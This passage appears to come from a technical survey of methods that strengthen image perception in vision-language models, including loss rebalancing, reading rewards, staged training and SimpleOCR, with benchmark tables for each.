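| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct inference | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o without vision, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, direct inference | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 with its small helper matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks and came within a point on the fourth. But DeepSeek-R1 already beat GPT-4o on MathVision without any image, so its win there comes more from reasoning than from the descriptions. The last two rows compare the designs more fairly because they use the same model as solver. In those rows, direct inference was better on three of the four benchmarks.

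The conversation itself contributed little. With GPT-4o as the solver, a single exchange scored 0.6 to 1.8 points lower than the full five turns. The training data also favoured images that people can easily put into words, because the researchers dropped every question for which eight simulated conversations had failed to produce the right answer.

### Giving reading more weight in training

Self-distillation and TIGER mostly teach a model to solve problems it can already read. Other methods train the reading itself, and they must give it enough weight. Wu, Lin and colleagues used graph-colouring and Sudoku tasks to separate reading from reasoning, and found that ordinary training gives reading too little weight.

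In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked examples, and every token counts equally. The description of the picture is short and the reasoning is long. Reading made up 2.2% of the tokens in graph colouring and 2.5% in Sudoku. For Qwen3-VL-2B on graph colouring, it contributed only 1.3% of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The researchers therefore averaged the loss separately over the two parts and set the balance directly:

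loss = λ × (average loss on reading tokens) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on reasoning tokens)

With λ = 0.2, reading gets a fifth of the weight, about nine times as much as before. A second method, NGDiff, sets the balance automatically at each training step so that both parts influence the model equally.

Reinforcement learning has a different problem, because a correct reading earns nothing if the reasoning afterwards goes wrong. In the researchers' samples, the reward had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.43 with correct reading and 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning. Giving the reading tokens more weight made matters worse here. What helped was a separate reward for reading:

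reward = α × (1 if the reading is correct) + (1 − α) × (1 if the answer is correct)

With α = 0.5, a response that reads the graph correctly but colours it wrongly gets 0.5 instead of 0. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved from start to finish.

| Training | Colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B | Colouring, InternVL3.5-2B | Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B | Sudoku, InternVL3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
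| Fine-tuning, standard | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning, best fixed λ | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Fine-tuning, NGDiff | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reading reward | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |

Rebalancing's largest gain was on Sudoku, where InternVL3.5-2B rose 18.2 points to 19.0%. The reading reward raised scores by up to 6.0 points, but it lowered the same model's score by 1.6 points in the other kind of training. With both methods, putting more weight on reading means less progress in reasoning for the same amount of training.

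The gains were smaller on real benchmarks. NGDiff raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 3.3 points on HallusionBench and 1.3 on MMMU-Pro, and left MathVerse unchanged. Real images rarely come with a correct reading that the model can be rewarded for matching, so a larger vision-language model judged whether each description was accurate and sufficient. This added about one point on two benchmarks and nothing on the third. The judge has to check every response during training, but none of these methods needs extra computation once the model is in use.

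Wu, Chen and colleagues instead train reading first. They write perception questions from detailed captions of photographs and keep only those that a model answers correctly from the caption but not from the image. The model trains on these, then on typed mathematics, and finally on visual reasoning. After this sequence, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 51.1% on four sets of visual mathematics problems, compared with 49.6% when the researchers mixed all the data and 45.2% before training. The order of training may not explain the whole gap between the staged and mixed versions, because the researchers trained the vision encoder only in the staged one.

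Reading errors also fell only a little. The judge model flagged them in 857 of 3,044 answers before training, 805 after mixed training and 781 after staged training. If the judge's labels are reliable, most of the accuracy gain over the untrained model must have come from something other than better reading. The order of the stages did matter for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 42.3% with perception first and 37.7% with the order reversed.

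### Drawing the question into the picture

A model can also have good reading skills and fail to use them. In *SimpleOCR*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) moved the typed questions of four visual reasoning benchmarks into the images, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by an average of 6.9 points. To fix this, they train the model on such images, using ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,500 problems. A program adds a white strip below each picture and writes the question there in a random font, colour and size. The typed prompt is only an instruction to answer the question in the image.

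The researchers then tested the model on the usual format, with typed questions (accuracy in per cent):

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on typed questions | Trained on drawn questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 37.6 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| MMK12 | 53.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| MathVerse | 43.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| MathVista | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| HallusionBench | 68.2 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
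| ChartQA | 79.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

Training on drawn questions produced higher scores than training on typed ones on every benchmark except Geometry3K, where the score was 0.9 points lower. Peng and colleagues explain that geometry depends more on logic than on reading text in the figure. The advantage averages only 1.4 points on the four benchmarks from MathVerse to HallusionBench, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 2.7%. Because these tests use typed questions, they don't measure how much of the original 6.9-point drop the training removed.

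The researchers advise against mixing the two formats. With half the training questions drawn and half typed, average accuracy was 49.3%, a point below training on typed questions alone, which they attribute to conflicting signals. But mixing isn't always harmful. Another method they report samples half of the responses to each problem from the typed version and half from the drawn one. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 44.5% on the four benchmarks, slightly above the 43.9% for drawn questions alone.

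Rendering the questions as images adds almost no overhead to training. But the method teaches a model to use a reading skill it already has, so it does little for a model that can't make out the text. Long questions also don't fit, because several paragraphs on one image would be too small for the vision encoder to resolve.
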